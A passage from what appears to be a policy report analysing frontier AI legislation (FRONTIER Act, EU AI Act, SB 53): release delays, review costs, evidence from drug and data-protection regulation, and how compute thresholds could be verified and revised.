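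### Developers for whom the same duty weighs differently

#### Developers that release their weights

Revenue is an especially poor measure of size for a developer that gives its models away. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion on training, releases all its weights, and earns $20 million from consulting. It would fall in FRONTIER's lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit, while a spending test would put it in the large tier.

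Other duties would have little effect once a model's weights are released for download. A developer cannot report incidents it does not know about, and copies running on other people's computers send it no data. The July text also counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, which makes no sense for weights that anyone may download. An emergency order would bind the developer and people who knowingly act with it, but probably not a stranger who already had a copy.

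A developer planning to publish weights could be required to test the model fully before release, and afterwards only to pass on serious incidents that users report. The EU partly follows this approach. It exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

That approach burdens small developers, who may release weights because they cannot afford to run a service for millions of people. If a full test costs $2 million, it adds less than 2% to the cost of a $140 million training run, but the fine-tuning firm could not afford it. A government could pay for the test the first time a small developer crosses the threshold.

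#### Universities

Few universities could pay $140 million for a single training run, so they are more likely to become frontier developers by accident, when researchers fine-tune a large downloadable model and publish the result. In FRONTIER's July text, making a frontier model available to outsiders counts as deployment unless the main purpose of the release is to develop or evaluate the model. A laboratory could therefore need a transparency report before posting its modified weights for other scientists to use.

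A university with a teaching hospital may have several billion dollars in annual revenue, so the revenue test would not keep it out of the large tier. It would stay out only because it spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

The RAISE bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities when doing academic research. That exemption protects ordinary science, but it could also cover a very large training run on a publicly funded supercomputer. Exempting small modifications to existing models instead would solve most of the universities' problem and help small companies in the same position. A university that trained a new model above the threshold would then have the same basic reporting duties as any other developer.

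#### Foreign developers

FRONTIER covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which on its face includes a foreign company that offers its model to Americans. However, the dollar tests apply unevenly across borders. A Chinese laboratory may pay its engineers less than an American one and receive cheap computing from its local government, so $1 billion of reported spending could represent much more development. Prices would distort a compute or capability test less, but officials would have more trouble verifying the figures abroad.

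Audits are even harder, because a foreign government might bar a company from letting an American assessor see its records or question its staff. Fines work only if the company has assets, customers or staff in the United States. The maker of a downloadable model may have none of these, even if thousands of American firms use the model.

The EU requires providers based elsewhere to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the documents and answers to regulators. That gives officials someone to contact, but a company with no European business has little reason to comply. For downloadable models, the United States could instead put a duty on the American cloud companies that offer them to customers. Under FRONTIER, those companies would not be frontier developers of the models they host, because they did not train them. A host could reasonably report serious incidents on its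 own service and check whether the government had tested a model. It should not have to produce the developer's training records or safety framework, because it has no way to obtain them.

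## Whether these rules slow useful AI development

Critics worry most that useful models will arrive late or never, a loss that estimates of compliance costs leave out. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warns that government review before release would become a bottleneck, and that officials could use it to extract concessions from developers. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) argues that delaying a valuable medicine harms patients because they have to wait for its benefits. The same reasoning applies to a model that could help find drugs, speed up research or repair software.

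Other critics worry about who builds AI, and where. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) finds that approval costs for medical devices favour experienced companies over small newcomers. In a 2025 open letter quoted by Vestbee, more than thirty founders and investors argued that the EU's AI Act would create an unpredictable environment and discourage investment. After the American restrictions of June 2026, the risk-analysis firm RANE wrote that such limits threatened to slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

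If these critics are right, rules meant to prevent a rare disaster do harm every year, and much of that harm goes unnoticed because nobody can count the models that companies never built.

### How long each duty can delay a release

The objection is much stronger against a licence than against a report.

| Duty | Longest delay before release |
|---|---|
| Registration or incident report | None |
| Report published with the model | The time needed to finish writing it |
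| Regular audit of the company | None, unless a bad result leads to an order |
| Review with a deadline | The deadline, such as 30 days |
| Licence with no deadline | No limit |

Europe's experience suggests that a light disclosure duty need not keep models off the market. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. When enforcement began on 2 August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries and estimated that 20 models still lacked one. Providers had released those models anyway, but the public did not get the information the duty was meant to provide.

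### What delayed models in Europe and America

The best evidence on delayed releases comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% of these models came out later than in the United States or not at all. In the UK, the figure was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation.

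Most of those cases involved data-protection law, especially its limits on training models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The study therefore can't show what happens when officials enforce the Act.

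The delays seldom kept Europeans from the strongest model. British users never waited for the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's capability index. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but developers in the EU could build applications with it from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, which accounted for a large share of such cases.

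Companies' claims that regulation delayed or blocked a product should be treated with some caution. According to CEPA, Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" when it kept a Llama model that handled images and sound out of Europe. That may be true, but a company lobbying for looser rules also benefits from saying so. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that the AI Act was cited for a delay at OpenAI, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. OpenAI may have been concerned about the coming rules, or the product may not have been ready.

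Comparing release dates with American ones also can't reveal delays from a rule that holds a model back everywhere, as an American review would. Two cases from mid-2026 give a little evidence about such delays. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The limited release of GPT-5.6 had lasted 12 days when reports of its clearance appeared. Both periods were shorter than the 30 days that the executive order allows for review.

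The suddenness of the export controls may have done more damage than their length. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and it shut off the models worldwide because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its lost access. The controls are evidence against leaving officials to improvise, but they are poor evidence against a scheduled review because they came after release.

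### What a 30-day hold would cost

The harm from a delay depends on how much better the new model is than the ones people already have. In an extreme case, Italy's data-protection regulator banned ChatGPT for about a month from 31 March 2023. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a paper by Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors, who compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%.

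That figure probably overstates the cost of a review. The ban took away a tool that people were already using, whereas a hold on a new model leaves them with the old one. Investors may also have feared that the ban would last longer than it did.

An invented example can set the cost of waiting against the harm a review might prevent, using the earlier rule that a duty should avert more expected harm than it costs. It makes four assumptions:

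- The new model is worth $1 billion more to society every 30 days than the models already available.
- A 30-day review costs $30 million to carry out.
- The model might cause a $100 billion catastrophe, and the review would avert 30% of that expected harm.
- If trusted partners, such as hospitals and software companies, can use the model during the review, society keeps 40% of the value it would otherwise lose.

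The review costs $1.03 billion in total without early access and $630 million with it. The table uses the same three probability estimates as the earlier example of experts who disagree.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm averted | Net result without early access | Net result with early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $15 million | –$1,015 million | –$615 million |
| 0.5% | $150 million | –$880 million | –$480 million |
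| 5% | $1.5 billion | $470 million | $870 million |

Early access saves $400 million in every case, but it does not change whether the review is worthwhile on any of the three experts' estimates. It would change the answer only if the chance of catastrophe were between 2.1% and 3.4%, the break-even points with and without early access. The answer depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe, for which the experts' estimates differ a hundredfold. The size of the catastrophe can also change the answer. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the second expert would also favour the review.

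Early access is still useful, but under Executive Order 14409 it begins only after the government's review, so the column without early access applies. Allowing some access before then would increase the risk of theft or misuse, which the example does not account for.

Reviewing fewer models can change whether review is worth its cost, even if experts still disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose developers release 20 such models a year, with an average 0.5% chance of catastrophe each. Holding all 20 would cost $20.6 billion and avert $3 billion of expected harm. If a capability test flagged two models that carry 80% of the total risk, or 4% each, holding only those two would cost $2.06 billion and avert $2.4 billion. The second expert should therefore reject a review of every model but accept a review of the two flagged models.

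The example treats all benefits alike, but delaying some does less harm than delaying others. A new drug takes 6.6 to 13 years to get through clinical trials and approval, according to Philipson and Sun, and a laboratory can often continue with an older model while a new one is under review. But if the project needs the new model, the delay can be deadly. If a drug that would save 12,000 lives a year arrives a month late, 1,000 people die whom it would have saved. Medical researchers are therefore good candidates for early access, provided the review has not found a biological danger.

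### What drug and device approval shows

A 1992 US law sought to speed up the strict review of new drugs. Drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return commits to reviewing most applications by a deadline. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the decline to the law and its renewals.

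Philipson and Sun estimated that patients and companies gained between $18 billion and $31 billion from that speed, based on the projected sales of 663 drugs and the added value of getting their benefits sooner. To estimate the harm, they counted the reported deaths linked to drugs that the FDA approved under the faster system and later withdrew. These deaths amounted to about 55,600 lost years of life, which they valued at between $5.6 billion and $16.6 billion.

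The faster system has a net benefit even when the lowest estimated gain is compared with the highest estimated loss, but only of $1.4 billion. The harm estimate omits nonfatal injuries, but it also attributes every reported death to the drug and assumes that a slower FDA would have rejected all the drugs it later withdrew.

#### Whether deadlines made reviewers careless

Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected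 what they considered errors in the data, accounted for other possible causes, and found that the link was no longer robust or statistically significant.

Comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 don't settle whether faster FDA approval made drugs less safe. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that the rate of later black-box warnings or withdrawals rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, looked at black-box warnings alone and found no significant change.

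Under a 30-day limit on AI reviews, officials may clear a borderline model on day 29 because they have run out of time. A short extension for specific unfinished tests would reduce that pressure with less delay than removing the deadline.

The drug figures do not apply well to AI models. The 1992 law helped cut approval times by ten months, while a 30-day review delays a model by one month at most. A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can report the injuries until regulators withdraw it, but a dangerous model could harm people who never used it. A single catastrophe could outweigh decades of ordinary losses, and regulators cannot estimate its likelihood from records of past withdrawals.

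#### Lighter review for established devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. In the strictest class, companies generally need clinical evidence before they can sell a device, and a survey put the average cost of getting through the process at $75 million. Rogers compared types of device that the FDA moved from the strictest class to the middle one with similar types that it did not move. Patent filings and product submissions for the types it moved rose by between 140% and 315%, with no significant increase in serious adverse events.

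Those percentages are based on small numbers. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, points out that the number of new devices per year rose by 2.3 from a base of 0.5. Still, innovation increased most among smaller firms with less experience of regulation, which is good evidence that approval costs can protect established companies.

Current AI bills impose much lower costs than that, at least as written. The estimates of staff time for frontier reports came to less than 1% of the cost of a large training run, and FRONTIER's July text limits its outside assessments to very large developers. A licence that required expensive trials from every developer would be much closer to the strictest device class.

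Rogers's results also concern established products. Loosening review early, while companies are still learning how a product can fail, can increase both innovation and risk. The most capable AI models are at that early stage, so the study is weak evidence for exempting them. It is better evidence for relaxing duties on older models once their dangers are well understood.

When the FDA moved medical devices from its middle regulatory class to its lightest, serious adverse events fell. Rogers attributes this partly to liability, because companies could no longer defend themselves in court by citing compliance with FDA rules and so had more reason to prevent injuries. A government that relaxes its reviews should therefore be wary of shielding developers from lawsuits at the same time.

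### What data-protection law did to apps and investment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to apply in May 2018, limits how companies may use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the losses included apps that many people would have used. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would lose 32% of the value they get from apps in the long run.

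Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. Europe also generated less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, which makes it less plausible that a European law caused a third of the apps to leave.

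The Oxford objection is convincing on the number of apps that disappeared, so one-third is a poor estimate of the law's effect. But Google's clean-up does not explain the results of a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law evidently discouraged some products, though probably far fewer than the one-third figure suggests.

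#### Investment in start-ups

Venture capital data avoid the problem with Google's store. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* compared investment in young European technology firms with investment in similar firms in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect, European firms made fewer deals and raised less money, and the effect was strongest for newer firms and those that relied on data. An organisation that had funded the research gave figures from it in a PR Newswire release: 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal.

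Such comparisons can overstate the worldwide loss. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to the United States, the gap between them would be 20 deals even though the total had not changed. Some investment does seem to have moved. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU and that investors turned towards firms closer to home. Investment that moves abroad is still a loss to the EU.

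The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person app company, while frontier AI laws apply to a handful of developers, most of them very large. The evidence is therefore a much stronger reason to exempt small firms from the heavier duties than to exempt a laboratory with billions of dollars to spend. Frontier AI laws could still hurt a start-up if they delay the model it depends on.

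There is little direct evidence on the AI Act's effects. A six-year study of health care, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, found no sustained, significant change in approvals of AI medical devices or in patent filings after the Act was announced, except in its OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. In their letter, the founders also predicted that the Act would undermine innovation. The results on approvals and patents are only weak evidence against that prediction, because an announcement costs companies much less than enforcement.

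### Whether China would gain

A 30-day government review of every model would delay each American release by a month, but the delays would not accumulate. For example, a laboratory might finish a model every four months and be seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. The reviews would shrink its lead in public releases to six months, and the lead would stay there because the laboratory can train its next model during each review. The lead would shrink further only if the company lost enough revenue, or enough experience with users, to slow its development.

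A 30-day hold matters more when the lead is short. AISI estimates that the lead in cyber skills is four to seven months, so a 30-day hold could use up between a seventh and a quarter of it. However, Chinese developers that distil American models also have to wait for the outputs, so a later release may slow them down too.

China already has a review close to licensing, in which officials withhold approval until they are satisfied with a model's safety and politics, according to Loesel. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier. They might have moved faster without the review, but their progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that any approval requirement would make a country lose the AI race.

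The argument is more persuasive for downloadable models, because US and EU rules barely reach their Chinese developers. After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights (CEPS, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that the US framework's hands-off treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that many of the best open models are Chinese.

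Unpredictable restrictions could help those companies even more. HSF Kramer warns businesses outside the United States that they may suddenly lose access to American models. After seeing Fable 5 go offline in June, a European bank might reasonably prefer a model it can keep on its own computers. GovAI suggests American national-security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. Foreign customers would have less reason to leave under a published procedure with a fixed deadline than under occasional bans without notice.

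### Whether governments would use approval to extract favours

In Loesel's example of political pressure, officials first make the reasonable demand that a developer show its model will not help build cyber weapons. A later administration then asks why the model disagrees with federal policy. A developer that is losing revenue every day has a strong incentive to give in.

China's experience shows that a limited review can grow into a much stricter one, but the Chinese government already controlled much of what people could publish. American drug law is a fairer test. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA blocked it within 180 days. In 1962, Congress required explicit approval before any new drug could be sold and made companies prove that their drugs worked. Congress later reduced some of the resulting delay with the 1992 deadlines, so the expansion could be partly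 reversed.

Loesel's preferred alternative is voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's centre a few weeks before release. This would cause little delay, but the government would still have leverage over developers, even without a licensing law. Earlier in 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in response to the company's limits on government use of its models, according to HSF Kramer. The risk of political favours is a good reason to reject an open-ended licence, but also to write the standard, the deadline and the right of appeal into law.

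### Whether clear rules help adoption

Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that it speeds up progress. A hospital may be more willing to buy a model that an independent body has tested, and a developer may invest more readily once it knows what the law requires. Taylor Wessing suggests that Europe's rules could be an opportunity for technology companies in the long run, despite short-term delays.

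GovAI's data give this argument some support. Delays in Europe became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model there. One possible reason is that regulators had clarified how data-protection law applied to language models. But the companies had also become more commercial and better at compliance, and the data do not show how much each change contributed. Britain had fewer delays than the EU under broadly similar data laws, which may be because its guidance was clearer, its enforcement was gentler, or both.

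Other evidence is less favourable. Rogers found that many more companies entered the market when the FDA relaxed its device rules. Fewer should have entered if strict approval built enough trust to attract new companies. The health-care study found no sustained increase or fall in patents or approvals after the EU announced the AI Act. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier AI law increased adoption, so a government should not count higher adoption as a benefit when it decides whether a duty is justified.

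Some also argue that moderate rules now would prevent harsher ones after a disaster. Disasters do lead to stricter laws. The 1938 drug law followed more than 100 deaths from a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The Harvard Gazette describes how drug approval slowed as the FDA added procedures after failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

But an existing law does not guarantee that a harsher one won't follow. Congress tightened drug law after thalidomide even though the 1938 review was already operating and the FDA had never approved the drug for sale in the United States. Moderate AI rules would protect against harsher ones only if they made a disaster less likely or gave officials a measured response that they chose to use instead of a ban.

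The events of 2026 are the best evidence for the second possibility. The administration first revoked the federal reporting rule, and within a year and a half it was using export controls to stop models. Under a statute with a review and a limited emergency power, the June order might have been narrower and given Anthropic time to respond. But this is only one case, and alarmed officials might have used export controls even with such a law.

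## Checking reports and revising the thresholds

A compute threshold depends on developers counting honestly, and officials have few independent ways to check the count. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives does not require developers to report a model's training compute in either the registration form or the transparency report. If a company put its total at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, it would file nothing, and the Under Secretary would have no figure to question. Congress could fix this by requiring every developer above 10^25 operations to file its total and show its calculation.

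The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring most providers of general-purpose models to document a model's training compute, training time and energy use, and to give the AI Office those records on request. A false compute figure is easier to spot when the office can check it against the training time and energy use.

### Records of how much computing took place

The best outside evidence available today comes from cloud companies. Ansari rates their billing records as usable now, because the companies already track which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw.

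Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^25 operations, but its cloud bills show 100 million chip-hours on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, those chips would perform 3.6 × 10^26 operations, so the reported figure means they ran at 22% of capacity. At 40% of capacity, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26, above the American threshold. The developer may have a good explanation, such as failed runs or chips used to answer customers' questions. The bills give officials a reason to ask for the training logs, but they do not prove that the report is false.

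Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on these chips at 40% of capacity, so a halfway warning would come at about 35 million. A customer that used three providers might never set off a warning, so a single agency would have to add up the totals. Developers with their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, would have to report their own use.

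No U.S. federal rule now requires any of this. The Commerce Department never finalised its 2024 reporting rule. A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have put chips and cloud computing under the same review office as frontier models, but it did not pass.

Electricity use is a rougher check. Using 100 million chip-hours in 60 days would take about 69,000 chips running at once. At 1.2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 83 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But other work, such as climate simulation, can also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. Software that classifies computing jobs by their power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when users cooperated. Even at that rate, it would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and nobody has systematically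 tested the software against users who disguise their work.

#### Measurement on the chip

A meter built into each chip could count operations wherever the chip was. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against deliberate tampering. One stronger design would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors apiece. Together they would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but nobody has a working prototype.

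Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, regulators could rely on the meters between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A law passed next year therefore has to work without them. Ansari argues that the meters only need to reveal tampering, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do. Making them impossible to tamper with would be much harder.

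| Method | Status, early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Companies keep them; no federal duty to share them | Developers' own data centres |
| Power monitoring | Sites already meter their power | Cannot identify the type of work |
| Job classification | Works in cooperative tests | Unproven against disguise |
| Outside audits | Illinois law; proposed in FRONTIER | May not check compute |
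| Penalties for false statements | In force in California and the EU; proposed in FRONTIER | Depend on someone finding the falsehood |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California; absent from FRONTIER's July text | Many employees fall outside it |
| Meters on chips | Proposed; need years of research | No working prototype |

### Auditors, penalties and employees

None of these records shows whether a developer reported its safety tests honestly, so someone has to repeat some of the tests. If a developer misreported 20 of 200 results, an examiner who reran 20 tests chosen at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one false result. FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but only at very large developers. The yearly audit of other large developers checks whether they followed their own frameworks, so an auditor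 might never recalculate a compute total or repeat a test. The regulations should require auditors to do both.

There may also be too few auditors at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must supply the first independent checks because no private market for them exists yet. If one develops, the government would gradually hand the work over to private firms. This would avoid a long wait for those firms, but the government is also short of testers.

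FRONTIER forbids developers from knowingly making a false or misleading statement in a transparency report, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban does not cover incident reports or the quarterly summaries of internal use, but a general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency about something important. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In the EU, a provider that answers a request for documents with misleading information risks the AI Act's usual maximum fine.

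How well a fine deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a large developer could gain $5 million by hiding a model from regulators for 300 days, with a 5% chance of discovery. FRONTIER's maximum penalty of $1 million a day would total $300 million, so the expected fine would be $15 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for a single violation would be $50,000. The developer would also risk its reputation, but California's fine alone would not deter it. The state could raise the maximum or check more often.

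Employees may be the most likely to expose a false compute total, since the engineers who run the training know how long it took. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, would have protected them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, its whistleblower protections covered the whole industry, did not expire and could not be waived by contract. FRONTIER's July text dropped these protections, and Congress should restore them. California's protections would probably not cover these engineers unless their work also involved safety incidents.

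### Who can move a threshold

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Under Secretary, by regulation | Up only | Public comment, then 180 days' notice |
| AI Act (EU) | European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | Parliament or Council can block it |
| SB 53 (California) | Legislature, advised by a state department | Up or down | A new statute |
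| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (US) | Congress, by joint resolution | Up or down | Both houses and the president |

A *delegated act* is a rule that the Commission makes under a power granted by an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object and can extend this by three more. The Commission can therefore change its threshold within months of deciding to. However, the AI Act requires changes only "when necessary", and Ansari points out that it contains no formula for adjusting the threshold. The Commission could leave an outdated threshold in place for years without having to explain why.

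SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered, which is a good test for any new threshold. But the legislature can ignore the advice, and even if it agreed, a recommendation made this January would probably not take effect until January 2028.

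Changing a threshold under the AI Risk Evaluation Act would be slower still, because a joint resolution needs the same votes and presidential signature as an ordinary law. This process gives the change the most democratic support, but it is a poor way to update a technical figure. Congress has not yet passed its first frontier AI law, and it might take just as long to agree on a new number.

FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider whether to raise them at least once every two years and publish the answer with reasons. It is unclear whether Rep. Lori Trahan's November revision keeps this rule. The reported changes concern self-improving AI and state laws.

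### A threshold that can only rise

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the amount halves every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 × (1/2)^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

operations in three years. That is an eighth of FRONTIER's threshold. The Under Secretary could leave the threshold alone, in which case the law would miss the model, or raise it to 2 × 10^26, in which case the model would be at a sixteenth of it. Only a threshold below 1.25 × 10^25 would cover the model again, and the bill does not allow that.

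The rule also conflicts with the bill's instruction to consider algorithmic efficiency when setting thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official cannot do. Under the July text, a state probably could not lower its own threshold either, because that would impose new duties on developers.

A reasonable argument for the restriction is that an agency that could lower its threshold could extend its authority to hundreds of small companies without a vote in Congress. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". But Congress could limit the power without removing it, for example by setting a floor of 10^25 and requiring published evidence for any cut. It can also overturn new regulations by joint resolution.

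The 180-day notice period would make more sense if the threshold could also be lowered, because companies need that time to prepare for new duties. Raising the threshold only removes duties, so the delay mostly makes companies wait for relief. Congress could let increases take effect immediately and keep the notice period for reductions.

#### Ordinary models above a fixed threshold

The opposite problem is that ordinary developers also use more compute each year. The table assumes that a typical commercial model takes 2 × 10^25 operations today and that this number doubles every year.

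| Years from now | Compute for today's 10^26 capability | Compute for a typical commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

By the third year, typical models are above 10^26, but they would also be more capable than today's frontier models because they would use more compute and better algorithms. Flagging them would be a false alarm, and a reason to raise the threshold, only if the danger has shrunk in the meantime. If defenders have used similar models to repair their software, a model with today's best hacking skills may add little risk, and officials can raise the threshold for cyber review. Help with making a known pathogen could be just as dangerous in three years, so a threshold meant to catch it should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to provide that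 help.

A single threshold cannot do both, which is another reason for a two-stage rule. The low threshold for notices and tests could then fall as the cost of dangerous capabilities falls, and a typical model above it would face no further duties if it passed its test.

The law should not fix the annual change in advance, because nobody knows the right rate. If the necessary compute fell sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the capability in the example would take about 4.6 × 10^23 operations after three years, 27 times fewer than if the compute halved each year. Forecasts of training compute can also be wrong. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected more of the major laboratories to cross 10^26 operations soon, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released the following year stayed below that level.

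### Records for judging a threshold

An agency can judge its threshold only if it knows about models both above and below it. FRONTIER would give the Under Secretary information mainly about models above the threshold, since developers of smaller models would not have to report even a theft of their weights. After two years, the agency would have plenty of evidence about harmless models above the threshold but almost none about dangerous models below it. That evidence could easily support raising the threshold, even if it was already too high.

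Four records would give a fairer picture.

| Record | Sign of a problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | Tests find dangerous abilities below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| Harmless models caught | Most models above it pass their tests easily | Raise it or lighten the duty |
| Review days used | Many reviews finish on the last day or late | Hire testers or review fewer models |
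| Incidents below the threshold | Thefts or attacks involve models that the law does not cover | Lower it or add a capability test |

Missed models are the hardest to count because nobody has to test them. The agency could test a random sample each year. If 60 models fell between 10^25 and 10^26, it could test 12 at $2 million each, for $24 million. Finding one dangerous model among the 12 would suggest about five among the 60, although the true number could be from one to about 20. Even this rough estimate would be useful, and several years of samples would narrow the range.

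When a model looks harmless, the agency should record its test results with the safeguards switched off. A model that looks harmless only because the law made its developer add a filter should not be counted as a false alarm. The agency should also record how close each model came to failing, since twenty models that barely passed are a weaker reason to raise the threshold than twenty that passed easily.

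Review times show whether the agency can keep up. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a review deadline binds only as far as the agency can meet it. An average could hide a shortage of capacity. If ten reviews took 10 days and ten took the full 30, the average would be 20 days, even though half the reviews used all the time allowed. The agency should therefore publish the share of reviews that finished in the last two days before the deadline or ran over, and note which tests the reviewers left out.

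To learn about incidents involving models below the threshold, the agency could accept voluntary reports from smaller developers and ask the police and cybersecurity agencies which models they find in their cases. It needs evidence like the NCSC's finding that attackers often use cheap downloadable models. Such cases do not always justify lowering the threshold, because new duties for a developer would do little good if attackers are using a model that anyone can already download.

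The Under Secretary could publish all four records with the review that FRONTIER requires every two years, though once a year would be better because the field changes quickly. But an official who chose the threshold has a reason to present it as a success. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would already report every year on the supply of assessors, so Congress could ask it to check these records too. Auditors with security clearance could check the records for the National Security Agency's classified cyber threshold. Without revealing the tests, they could publish the number of models reviewed, the number found to be covered and the days each review took.

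In California, the Department of Technology could include the records in its yearly recommendations, using the incident data that the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing in 2027. In the EU, the AI Office holds the documents, and the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts could review the office's figures. Each place has only a handful of developers, so some counts would identify a company, and officials may have to combine several years or publish ranges.
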